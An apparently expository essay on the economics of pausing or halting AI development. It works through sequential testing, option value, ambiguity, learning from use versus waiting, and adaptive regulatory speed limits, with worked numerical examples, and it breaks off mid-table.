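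An analyst with a single probability expects the signal to drift one way or the other and eventually reveal the mix. The player has a range of probabilities and plans for the worst case, in which the evidence stays near the middle. When the signal leans towards red, she calculates its next movement using the probability in her range that most favours blue. When it leans towards blue, she uses the one that most favours red. She therefore expects learning to be slow and expensive. Her caution also makes a bet on the second urn less attractive, so a small amount of evidence would not change her choice. If the range is wide enough, no amount of evidence seems worth its price.

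The result also depends on several assumptions that fit the committee badly. Epstein and Ji allow for only two hypotheses, and the player knows exactly how the signal behaves under each, so she is unsure only about which one is true. An AI committee may also be unsure how often a dangerous model would fail its tests. The player also has a safe alternative, since the odds on the first urn are the same whatever the second contains. Halting AI development is less certain, because nobody knows exactly what benefits it would give up.

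Epstein and Ji also require the player's plan to be time-consistent, meaning she still wants to follow it when the time comes to act. To ensure this, they widen the set of scenarios she considers, so the worst case can draw on different parts of her range at different times. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, drop this requirement and find that ambiguity can lengthen or shorten an inquiry.

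They give the example of a biotech executive looking for proof that a drug works. If she assigned a single probability to the drug working, she would eventually give up after searching without success. If she instead has a range of probabilities, her worst case at first is that the drug is useless and the search will waste money. Near the point where she would have given up, her worst case becomes that the drug works and she has just been unlucky, so she keeps searching for longer than she originally planned. If she foresees this, she may protect herself by sometimes ending the search much earlier, before her worst case changes. A committee looking for conclusive proof of a hidden danger could likewise close some inquiries too soon and let others run too long.

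Whether this happens depends on what the committee counts as a loss. Auster and colleagues note that ambiguity matters in this way only if the worst case depends on the action. If the committee values halting equally whether or not the programme was dangerous, its worst case is always danger. If the probability of danger ranges from 10% to 40%, it would act as if it were sure the probability was 40%. If it also counts the wrongful halting of a good programme as a loss, its worst case can change, as the executive's does.

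In other models, ambiguity is a reason to stop early. In *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, Huang and Yu (2021) study an investor who can leave an uncertain project, and find that the more the investor dislikes ambiguity, the sooner they want to leave. This does not contradict the executive's long search, because leaving a project is closer to halting a programme than to ending a study of it. Together, these models give the committee no general reason to assume that deeper uncertainty calls for more study.

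### Evidence that puts people at risk

The assumption that fits AI worst is that collecting evidence exposes no one to the risk. In Wald's test, an observation takes time or money. In Epstein and Ji's model, the payoff comes only after learning ends, and they contrast this with problems in which each action brings both a payoff and new information. Sampling a factory's output does not make the rest of it more dangerous, but if the committee's reviews depend on a model already in use, people are exposed to it for as long as the reviews continue.

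Suppose a dangerous programme has a 1% chance of causing harm each quarter. If it keeps running for the 136 quarters that the weakest test needs on average, the chance of harm is about 75%. Over the five quarters that the strongest test needs, it is about 5%. Better tests therefore reduce the danger people face before the committee decides, as well as the time it takes to decide.

The committee could try to count this exposure among the downsides of a review. For a programme that stays in use, the expected harm over the next quarter is the probability that it is dangerous, times the quarterly hazard rate, times the size of the loss. At a 20% probability of danger and a 1% hazard rate, that is 0.2% of the loss. If worrying results raise the probability to 40%, the expected harm doubles. The committee therefore cannot calculate the expected harm during a review without first estimating the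 probability of danger, which the review is meant to measure.

If the hazard rate rises from one model to the next, even the shape of the boundary is uncertain. Fudenberg and colleagues find that when the cost of waiting can change freely over time, almost any boundary could be the best one.

The problem is clearest when the only evidence is whether a catastrophe has happened. With the same 1% hazard rate, and assuming a safe programme never causes a catastrophe, each quarter without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.99. The committee would need about 293 such quarters in a row, or 73 years, to reach Wald's lower boundary and declare the programme safe. A dangerous programme would have about a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe before then. The test would still meet its 5% error rate, because each of those catastrophes would count as a correct detection.

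## What it is worth to keep a choice open

Some decisions about AI are much harder to reverse than others. Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible act has an added drawback because whoever takes it loses the chance to use later information.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, illustrates the idea with a tract of land that someone can develop now or later, but can't restore once it is developed. If the benefits will become clearer in the meantime, a planner who compares only today's expected values may develop too soon. This planner overlooks what economists call quasi-option value, which is the value of future information to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and it can't be negative, because the planner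 can ignore the information.

### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it could never recall. Publishing is worth 100 if the model is safe and −300 if it is harmful, and the probability that it is safe is 0.8. The expected value of publishing now is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

If the developer had to choose today, it should publish. But suppose research will reveal within a year whether the model is safe. The developer can wait, then publish only if the answer is good. If a year's delay reduces the value of publishing by 10%, waiting is worth

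0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72.

Waiting is better by 52. It avoids an expected harm of 60 and gives up 8, which is 10% of the expected benefit of 80.

The research might also fail. Let *k* be the chance that it gives a full answer within the year. If it doesn't, the developer is back where it started, with a choice worth 20. Waiting once is then worth

0.9 × (80*k* + 20(1 − *k*)),

which is more than 20 whenever *k* is above about 4%. Even a one-in-twenty chance of an answer would justify the delay. If the chance were the same every year, it would also justify waiting again after each failure, and the answer would take 20 years to arrive on average. When nothing can resolve the uncertainty, though, OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing.

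Waiting becomes less attractive as delay becomes more expensive:

| Value lost in a year's delay | Worth of waiting for a certain answer | Lowest chance of an answer that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 4% |
| 20% | 64 | 8% |
| 50% | 40 | 33% |
| 75% | 20 | 100% |

A model that newer ones will soon overtake could easily lose half its value in a year. The developer would then need a one-in-three chance of getting an answer to justify waiting. If the loss were more than 75%, it should publish now even if waiting were certain to bring an answer.

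A partial answer can also be worth waiting for, but only if it could change the decision. With these payoffs, the break-even probability of harm is again 25%. Suppose the developer can wait a year for a test as accurate as the committee's earlier one, which 60% of harmful models and 40% of safe ones would fail. A failure would be just enough to make the developer keep the weights private. Waiting for this test is worth 21.6, compared with 20 for publishing now. If instead 50% of harmful models and 45% of safe ones failed, a failure would raise the probability of harm only to about 22%. The developer would publish whatever the result, so waiting would only reduce the value of publishing from 20 to 18.

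### How large the effect is

Economists have defined the value of waiting in two ways. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applied similar reasoning to business, measure what a firm gains from being able to postpone a decision. Fisher argued that this was formally equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that the two are related but distinct. In the example with a certain answer, quasi-option value is 54, the difference between waiting with the research (72) and waiting without it (18). Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 52, the difference between waiting with the research (72) and publishing now (20). The second figure is lower because it accounts for what is lost by delaying.

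Estimates of the value of keeping a choice open vary widely across real decisions. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but had much less effect than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

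The rule that irreversibility calls for caution also has exceptions, particularly when the choice is how much to do rather than just whether to act. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### The investment threshold

The business version of the theory is called "real options" because it treats an opportunity to invest as a call option, which is the right, without the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings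 an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

In most real projects, the uncertainty doesn't end after a year. Pindyck therefore also considers a project whose value *V* keeps fluctuating at random, and which a firm can start at any time by paying an unrecoverable cost *I*. The firm should invest once *V* reaches

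*V*\* = *I* × β/(β − 1),

where

β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √([(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²).

Here *r* is the interest rate. The payout rate δ is the yearly income that the firm gives up while it waits, as a share of the finished project's value. The volatility σ measures how much the project's value typically changes in a year.

If the interest and payout rates are both 4% and volatility is 20%, the term (*r* − δ)/σ² is zero and β is ½ + √(¼ + 2), which equals 2. The threshold is then 2*I*, so the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should invest. Raising volatility to 30% lifts the threshold to about 2.8 times the cost, because the firm can learn more by waiting. Doubling the payout rate to 8%, with volatility at 20%, lowers the threshold to about 1.4 times the cost, because the firm forgoes more in payouts while it waits.

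A firm doesn't have to hit the threshold exactly. In *Will Real Options Ever Get the Respect They Deserve?*, Sick gives an example in which a project costing $100 should begin when its value reaches $319. Under the same formula, beginning at $250 would lose only about 2% of the option's value, while beginning at $110, when the project barely covers its cost, would lose almost 80%.

These multiples don't transfer directly to AI. In Pindyck's model, the firm can always see the project's current value and can lose no more than it paid. A committee reviewing an AI programme can't observe the programme's net benefit, and a catastrophe could cause losses far greater than the money spent on development. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, cautions that a series of decisions is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and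 a meaningful choice still to make. Keeping a dangerous programme running "to preserve the option" could fail the limited-downside condition. Managers also sometimes use the language of options to justify projects they never intend to stop.

### The same reasoning delays quitting

Option value can be as much a reason not to stop as a reason not to start, since in both cases waiting shows whether the present situation lasts. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) quotes Dixit's description of the theory as one of "optimal inertia". He observed that a firm may sensibly turn down an investment that looks very profitable, while a farmer making large losses may sensibly keep farming in case conditions improve.

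The result is hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause has gone. In Pindyck's example, a strong dollar attracts foreign companies to the United States, and their sales there can stay high after the dollar weakens. A company that has paid to enter a market is reluctant to leave because it would have to pay again to return.

A small calculation shows how this could work for an AI programme. Suppose starting the programme costs 20, which can't be recovered, and stopping it is free. This year, its benefits and harms cancel out. Next year, the committee will learn whether the programme will gain 10 or lose 10 every year from then on, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A benefit one year away is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today, so an endless gain of 10 a year is worth 100 on the day it begins.

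If the programme has not started, starting now is worth −20 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. Waiting, and paying the 20 only after good news, is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 36, so the committee should wait.

If the programme is already running, continuing for the year is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45. Stopping now and paying 20 to restart after good news is worth 36. The committee should therefore continue, even though the evidence is the same.

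More generally, the committee in this example should start the programme only if this year's net benefit is above 11, and stop it only if the net benefit is below −9. Between those figures, it should leave the programme as it is, whether running or not. If starting were free, the two thresholds would be the same.

This is not the sunk-cost mistake, because the committee considers only the 20 it would have to spend again.

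The example also assumes that running the programme for another year is not especially dangerous. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 would reduce this year's expected net benefit from zero to −10, just enough to make stopping the better choice.

### What cannot be undone

Since option value can support either course, the committee has to ask which act would be harder to reverse. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is deciding whether to offer its model as a service, which it can shut down. The payoffs are the same, except that if the model proves harmful, the developer can withdraw it after a year with a loss of 30 instead of 300. Acting now is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30, or 74, slightly more than the 72 from waiting. As long as the loss before withdrawal stays below 40, the developer should act now and withdraw the model later if it proves harmful.

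Waiting can also be irreversible. If the chance of the opportunity disappearing during the year were above 72%, the developer should publish now, because the expected value of waiting would fall below 20. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but warming during a delay may also be irreversible.

Continuing AI development can close off choices in several ways:

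- **Released weights.** Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares ways of releasing a model and charges open release a one-time cost for being irreversible.
- **Knowledge.** *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research itself as irreversible, since people who have learnt how to build a bomb will go on knowing how.
- **Dependence.** A hospital that reorganises its work around an AI system may lose the staff and skills it would need to manage without it.
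- **Catastrophe.** Some harms would be permanent, and the worst could leave nobody able to make a later choice.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose scale can only grow. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if bad news arrives, but it also delays any benefits. The assumption that scale can never shrink is reasonable for published weights or knowledge, but too strong for an AI model that a developer runs on its own computers and can switch off.

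Halting may break up a research team, delay a treatment until it is too late for some patients, or cause a developer to lose its lead. Pindyck notes that firms sometimes have to invest quickly to keep rivals out, and counts spending on new workers as partly irreversible because hiring, training and firing are expensive.

The losses from halting are generally easier to repair than the worst losses from continuing, because a developer can pay to hire a new team but cannot undo a catastrophe that kills millions of people. How strongly this favours halting depends on how likely such a catastrophe is, which the evidence leaves unclear. A pause in which the developer keeps its staff and continues safety research preserves more options than dismissing everyone would.

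Even the more reversible choice can harm people. Keeping weights private leaves the developer free to publish them later, but Commey argues that it may delay defenders of computer systems more than sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find a substitute. In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. These figures come from assumed rates, not measurements, and they don't show that publishing is better. Publishing also helps less capable attackers, who might otherwise have had no access. Each of the four release policies in the model is best under some assumptions.

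### When nobody knows the odds

All these calculations assign a single probability to each outcome. Under Knightian uncertainty, a developer that follows the maxmin rule instead judges each option by its worst case.

Suppose the probability that the model is safe could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. In the worst case, publishing the weights now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, compared with 20 when the probability was exactly 0.8. Waiting a year for a certain answer is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100, or 63, compared with 72. The uncertainty reduces the value of publishing by 40 but the value of waiting by only 9.

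*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) finds the same pattern for a firm that owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory to use it. Ordinary risk and Knightian uncertainty both make the firm more likely to wait, but for different reasons. When the possible profits spread further apart at known odds, the patent becomes more valuable, because the firm can build in good conditions and stay out in bad ones. A wider range of probabilities makes the patent less valuable, but the firm still waits because the value of a finished factory falls even more.

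Miao and Wang show that this result depends on whether acting ends the uncertainty. In one of their examples, an investor can pay 145 for a project now worth 100. Its value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods, and a payoff one period away counts for a fifth as much as one today. After one rise, the project is worth 150, and buying it brings a guaranteed profit of 5. After a second rise, it would be worth 225 and the profit would be 80.

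If the chance of a second rise is one half, waiting for it is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80, or 8, so the investor should wait. If the chance could be either one half or one quarter, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.25 × 80, or 4, in the worst case, so the investor should take the 5 immediately. Knightian uncertainty makes the investor act sooner here because it affects only the value of waiting. In Nishimura and Ozaki's model, the firm is still unsure of its profits after building the factory, so the uncertainty also affects the value of acting.

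Alvarez and Christensen (2019), in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*, prove a more general version of the result for acting sooner. If uncertainty about the odds leaves the payoff from acting unchanged, it can only shrink the set of situations in which waiting is best. Some evidence from execut​ives' stock options, where exercising an option and selling the shares brings a known sum, fits this. Izhakian and Yermack, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, find that executives hold their options longer when share prices are more volatile, but tend to exercise them earlier when uncertainty about the odds is greater.

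Miao and Wang apply the same distinction to a firm deciding whether to close. If the firm knows what it would receive by closing, more doubt about its future profits makes it close sooner. If it becomes less sure what it would receive, it stays open longer. When both kinds of doubt increase, either effect can be stronger.

Knightian uncertainty is a reason to delay publishing weights, because the danger would remain unclear after they were public. For a programme that is already running, it can be a reason to halt sooner, provided the committee has a fairly good idea of what halting would involve. If the committee is just as unsure whether its researchers would return after a halt or what benefits people would miss, the theory doesn't settle whether uncertainty is a reason to halt or to continue.

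## Learning by waiting and learning by continuing

Waiting has option value because later evidence could change the decision, so the case for a pause depends largely on where that evidence would come from. A pause allows time to learn by waiting but delays what would be learned by continuing development.

### What a quiet period shows

Much of the evidence about a running programme is that nothing has gone wrong. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, study how people should learn from this. In their model, people choose between a familiar machine and a new one that may be unreliable. In the simplest version, a good new machine never breaks down, while a bad one breaks down at random at a known average rate. One breakdown proves that the machine is bad, and each day without one makes it a little more likely to be good.

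Suppose a dangerous AI programme would reveal itself at an average rate of λ times a year, and a safe one would never cause an alarm. The chance that a dangerous programme stays quiet for *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), so

odds of danger after *t* quiet years = odds before × e^(−λ*t*).

If the probability of danger starts at 20%, three quiet years change it as follows:

| When a dangerous programme would reveal itself | Probability of danger after three quiet years |
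|---|---|
| Once in 2 years on average (λ = 0.5) | 5% |
| Once in 20 years on average (λ = 0.05) | 18% |
| Only at capabilities not yet reached | 20% |

In the last case, a dangerous programme would have shown as few warning signs as a safe one, so their absence does not indicate whether the programme is safe.

People who agree about the record can therefore draw different conclusions from it. In 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the request had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Any of the three rows could describe that quiet period of about three years. Two months after their judgment, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk.

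Keller and Rady also consider machines that sometimes fail even when they are good. Suppose a safe programme has an incident once in ten years on average, and a dangerous one has an incident once in two. If the probability of danger starts at 20%, three years without an incident lower it to about 7%. A single incident at the start would instead raise it to 56%, so an incident is strong evidence of danger but not proof.

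The chance to learn can justify continuing with something that otherwise looks like a bad bet. Suppose stopping the programme gives up a benefit of 1 a year. A dangerous programme has a breakdown once in two years on average, at a loss of 10 each time, so it loses 5 a year from breakdowns. A committee that ignored the chance to learn would continue only if the probability of danger were below 20%. A committee that will stop for good at the first breakdown can accept a higher probability, up to

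*p*\* = *s*(*r* + λ) / (λ(*rh* + *s*)),

where *s* is the yearly benefit lost by stopping, *h* is the loss from a breakdown and *r* is the interest rate. At 5% interest, the threshold is 73%. If breakdowns are ten times rarer and ten times worse, the average yearly loss is the same, but the threshold falls to 33% because the warning comes later and does more damage. The formula also assumes that the committee can survive the first breakdown and will stop immediately afterwards.

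In this model, people learn about the new machine only while somebody is using it. If everyone returns to the familiar one, the probability of danger stays where it was. One company can still learn from another's experience. Keller and Rady give the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

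### When evidence comes with time

The best-known economic argument for slowing the spread of AI assumes that people learn about the danger whether or not they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their main result depends on these assumptions:

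- If a disaster is coming, it arrives at an average rate λ that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology.
- A sector using the new technology when disaster strikes may be unable to switch back.
- The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, and is at least as large as the output the technology produces.
- The planner weighs gains and losses by their expected value, with no added dislike of risk.

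A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it later. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt first, while the others wait for more evidence.

Adoption should usually speed up later. Expected damage is proportional to the probability of a disaster, so halving that probability roughly doubles the damage a planner can risk. A fall from 4% to 2% can therefore justify adoption in as many new sectors as a fall from 20% to 10%, or more.

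Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster and a λ of 0.05, the same figures as in the middle row of the earlier table. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted the technology if no disaster has happened:

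| Years since the start | Growth advantage of 0.6 points a year | Growth advantage of 1.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology should have slightly more users at first, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it should then spread more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging, since the damage grows with capability. It also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the technology's total benefit lies in the distant future. If the technology's growth rate were almost equal to the planner's discount rate, the best level of adoption would be close to zero.

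When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more. The timescales of 40 to 60 years come from an illustration, not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% starting probability by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms.

The model supports delaying the use of AI more strongly than pausing its development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate no matter how few sectors adopt it, so somebody is still building better systems while the planner waits. A pause in pretraining would stop that improvement, a case the model does not include.

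Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also accept that early use might teach people something, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

### When evidence comes only from use

If people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, the need to learn may be a reason not to delay. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse that adoption.

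Gans uses a two-period model. In the first period, a planner chooses how widely to use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the period equals the level of use, so the chance is zero with no use, one in ten at a tenth of full use, and 100% at full use.

Suppose full use gains 1 in each period if AI is safe and loses 3 if it is harmful. Without any learning, the planner should use AI if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the probability is 30%, the planner can withdraw AI after the first period, and a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 as much as one in the first. Full use has an expected value of

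0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

in the first period. The planner will then know whether AI is safe and continue only if it is, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.63. The total is 0.43, so the planner should accept an expected loss now in order to learn. This remains true for any probability of harm up to about 39%.

If nobody can reduce the use of AI once it has spread, even if the first period reveals harm, the planner should be more cautiousởat the start. With the same payoffs, full use is best only if the probability of harm is below about 15%. At 20%, the planner should start at about 69% of full use. At 27%, the best starting level is about 45% of full use, although a planner who expected to learn nothing would not use AI at all. Above about 29%, the planner should not start.

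Gans calls evidence that doesn't require adoption "lab learning", and compares the two kinds with a case in which the planner learns nothing:

| Source of evidence | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, and often faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, with no change if pessimistic |

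Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay belongs in the bottom right of this table. Lab learning makes no difference when adoption is reversible, because a planner who can withdraw AI later doesn't need to wait for lab results.

The argument for learning through use is much weaker when the possible loss is a catastrophe. If AI brings a gain of 1 when it is safe and a loss of 99 when it is harmful, the chance to learn and withdraw raises the acceptable probability of harm from 1% to only about 1.9%. Gans mainly considers harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says most worry about catastrophe is about future, more general AI.

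### Starting with a few users

Gans's two-period model makes learning proportional to use, but a small trial might reveal much more than its size suggests. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first few users provide the most information. In their model, the chance of learning about an AI system's harms from *n* users is

(*n*/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that would make learning certain, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose κ is one million and α is one half. A test with 10,000 users then has a 10% chance of producing information, compared with 1% if learning were proportional to use. This strengthens the case for a limited test, though the curve is an assumption and not an estimate from data.

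They also allow the developer and the regulator to disagree about the danger. Economists often recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others, but here such taxes can fail:

- If the developer pays only after harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much.
- If the regulator sets the tax in advance, it has to correct for the developer's optimism. The regulator can't observe that optimism, and the developer can reduce its bill by pretending to be worried.

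Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limits on the number of users. The regulator first decides whether the system is safe enough for full release or needs a test on a limited group. After a test, it either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This works without the regulator knowing what the developer believes. However, Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their approach gives no protection against a regulator who is wrong about the danger.

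Developers sometimes run limited tests by choice. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the company restricted access to its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks. A firm that wants to use AI faces a smaller version of the same choice. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm that runs a pilot learns how AI works in its own business, while a firm that waits sees the technology improve but learns nothing specific to its business.

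The test is valuable because the regulator can act on the result. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a single decision, so the regulator has no later choice that a test could inform. In that case, the regulator should allow a release if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may also not know what the developer is learning. *Robust Technology Regulation* studies this problem when evidence arrives only as the technology advances. Suppose a developer will continue while the probability of danger is below 30%, but society would want it to stop above 10%. If the evidence keeps the developer's estimate at 25%, the developer will continue when society would want it to stop. A tax on development may not prevent this, and the resulting losses could be unlimited. The regulator can prevent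 it with a hard quota on how far development can go, and can raise the quota as its own evidence improves.

*Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, adds learning by waiting. A developer chooses the scale of its technology in each period and can never reduce it. Both a larger scale and the passage of time can bring new evidence. The developer sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. It is also more willing to take risks than society, because it doesn't bear all the harm or receives an outsized share of the gains.

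The best policy in this setting is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator updates each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled development and had only its own information. The developer can choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax or penalty.

For example, suppose a developer has trained a model with one unit of computing power, and the regulator caps training at two units this year. If the year's evidence is reassuring, the regulator might raise the cap to four. If it is worrying, the cap stays at two, and a developer that has already reached it has to pause.

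Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. Society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the developer privately learns and however much risk it is willing to take. If the developer reaches the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops earlier, it has probably seen something worrying, since it is more eager than the regulator to continue. Stopping early also leaves it able to stay at a smaller scale if more bad news arrives.

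Other policies can match this guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. Suppose it sets the same cap and also promises the developer a bonus for reaching it. The cap still protects society in the worst case, but once the programme is under way, the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus, which might lead the developer to ignore private bad news and keep growing. The regulator has no such reason to change an adaptive speed limit, so it can follow one without binding itself in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only time-consistent policy with that guarantee.

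This result assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. The policy could still change if a new government cared less about safety or if officials gave in to lobbying. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap.

The guarantee covers uncertainty about the developer, but not Knightian uncertainty about the technology. The regulator starts with a single probability of danger, which the developer shares, and knows how good or bad each outcome would be for society. It also knows what kind of evidence it can expect from waiting and from a larger scale. Without that knowledge, it could not decide where to set the cap. A regulator who agreed with Acemoglu and Lensman about learning might set a lower cap than one who agreed with Gans. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide them.

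### Which harms suit which model

Gans's model is best suited to harms that depend on how people respond to AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's research, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. For instance, laboratory tests of how well a model writes essays can't show how students will study once they all have one.

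Education is also Acemoglu and Lensman's example of a use that might be impossible to reverse, even after it became clear that students were learning less. If they and Gans (2024) are both right, schools need real experience with AI but may not be able to withdraw it once it is everywhere. A trial in a few schools would be safer than national adoption or a ban. Gans similarly recommends, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

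Acemoglu and Lensman's model is a better guide to whether a developer should publish the weights of an AI model that might help someone build a weapon, because testers can study the finished AI model under controlled conditions and publication is irreversible. Waiting is less useful if more powerful AI models appear before the tests finish, as happened during Anthropic's laboratory trial on weapons.

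Some harms become visible only after a technology has been widely used for some time. If doctors gradually lose skills because they rely on AI, neither a short trial nor a long study of an AI model that no doctor used would reveal it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for such side effects, which appear only after the technology has been at a certain scale for long enough. A speed limit would let use grow in stages, with time between them for slow effects to appear.

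The hardest case is a danger that appears only at capabilities no model has reached. Studying today's models might reveal little about it, and building a more capable one could itself be dangerous. Smaller steps would help if the danger grew gradually, because each model would give some warning about the next. If the danger appeared suddenly, limiting the pace of development would delay it but give no warning.

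Delay could still be valuable if people used the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a harmful technology can become beneficial as researchers develop protections and governments write better rules. They assume this change happens no faster at larger scales, and perhaps more slowly, since harm is harder to mitigate there. In that case, a pause could reduce the danger even if it produced no evidence about whether the danger was real.

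## How long to pause, and what rivals change

Suppose researchers can use a pause to make a powerful AI system safer before anyone launches it. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of the launch, but people face other dangers in the meantime. The best length depends on how fast the launch risk falls and how fast the other dangers add up.

### A simple timing rule

Let *p* be the probability that launching the system causes a catastrophe, and suppose safety research lowers it at a constant proportional rate *g*. Let *m* be the background hazard, the yearly rate of death from everything else. The chance of surviving both a wait of *t* years and the launch is

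e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*).

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate *m* and raises the second at the rate *g* × *p*/(1 − *p*). The best moment to launch is when the two rates are equal, which happens when

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *g*).

If the risk is already below that level, waiting doesn't help. The table uses a background hazard of 2.5% a year, equivalent to an average of 40 more years of life, and a starting risk of 50%.

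| Rate of safety progress (*g*) | Fall in launch risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 56% | None | 50% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |

The wait is short when progress is very slow, because a year's delay adds more risk than it removes, and also when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. A short wait therefore doesn't show that the launch is safe. In the top row, the rule allows a launch with an even chance of catastrophe.

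The rule assumes that life after a successful launch would be so much better than life now that only the chance of reaching it matters. It gives no weight to the years before the launch, so it never recommends giving up the launch altogether. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on what a successful launch would bring.

### What extra wealth is worth

If the benefit is higher income, the answer depends on how much people value extra income once they are already fairly rich. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year while in use, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how long to run it.

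Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth. As people become richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the risk then offsets the entire 10% gain.

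How soon that happens depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
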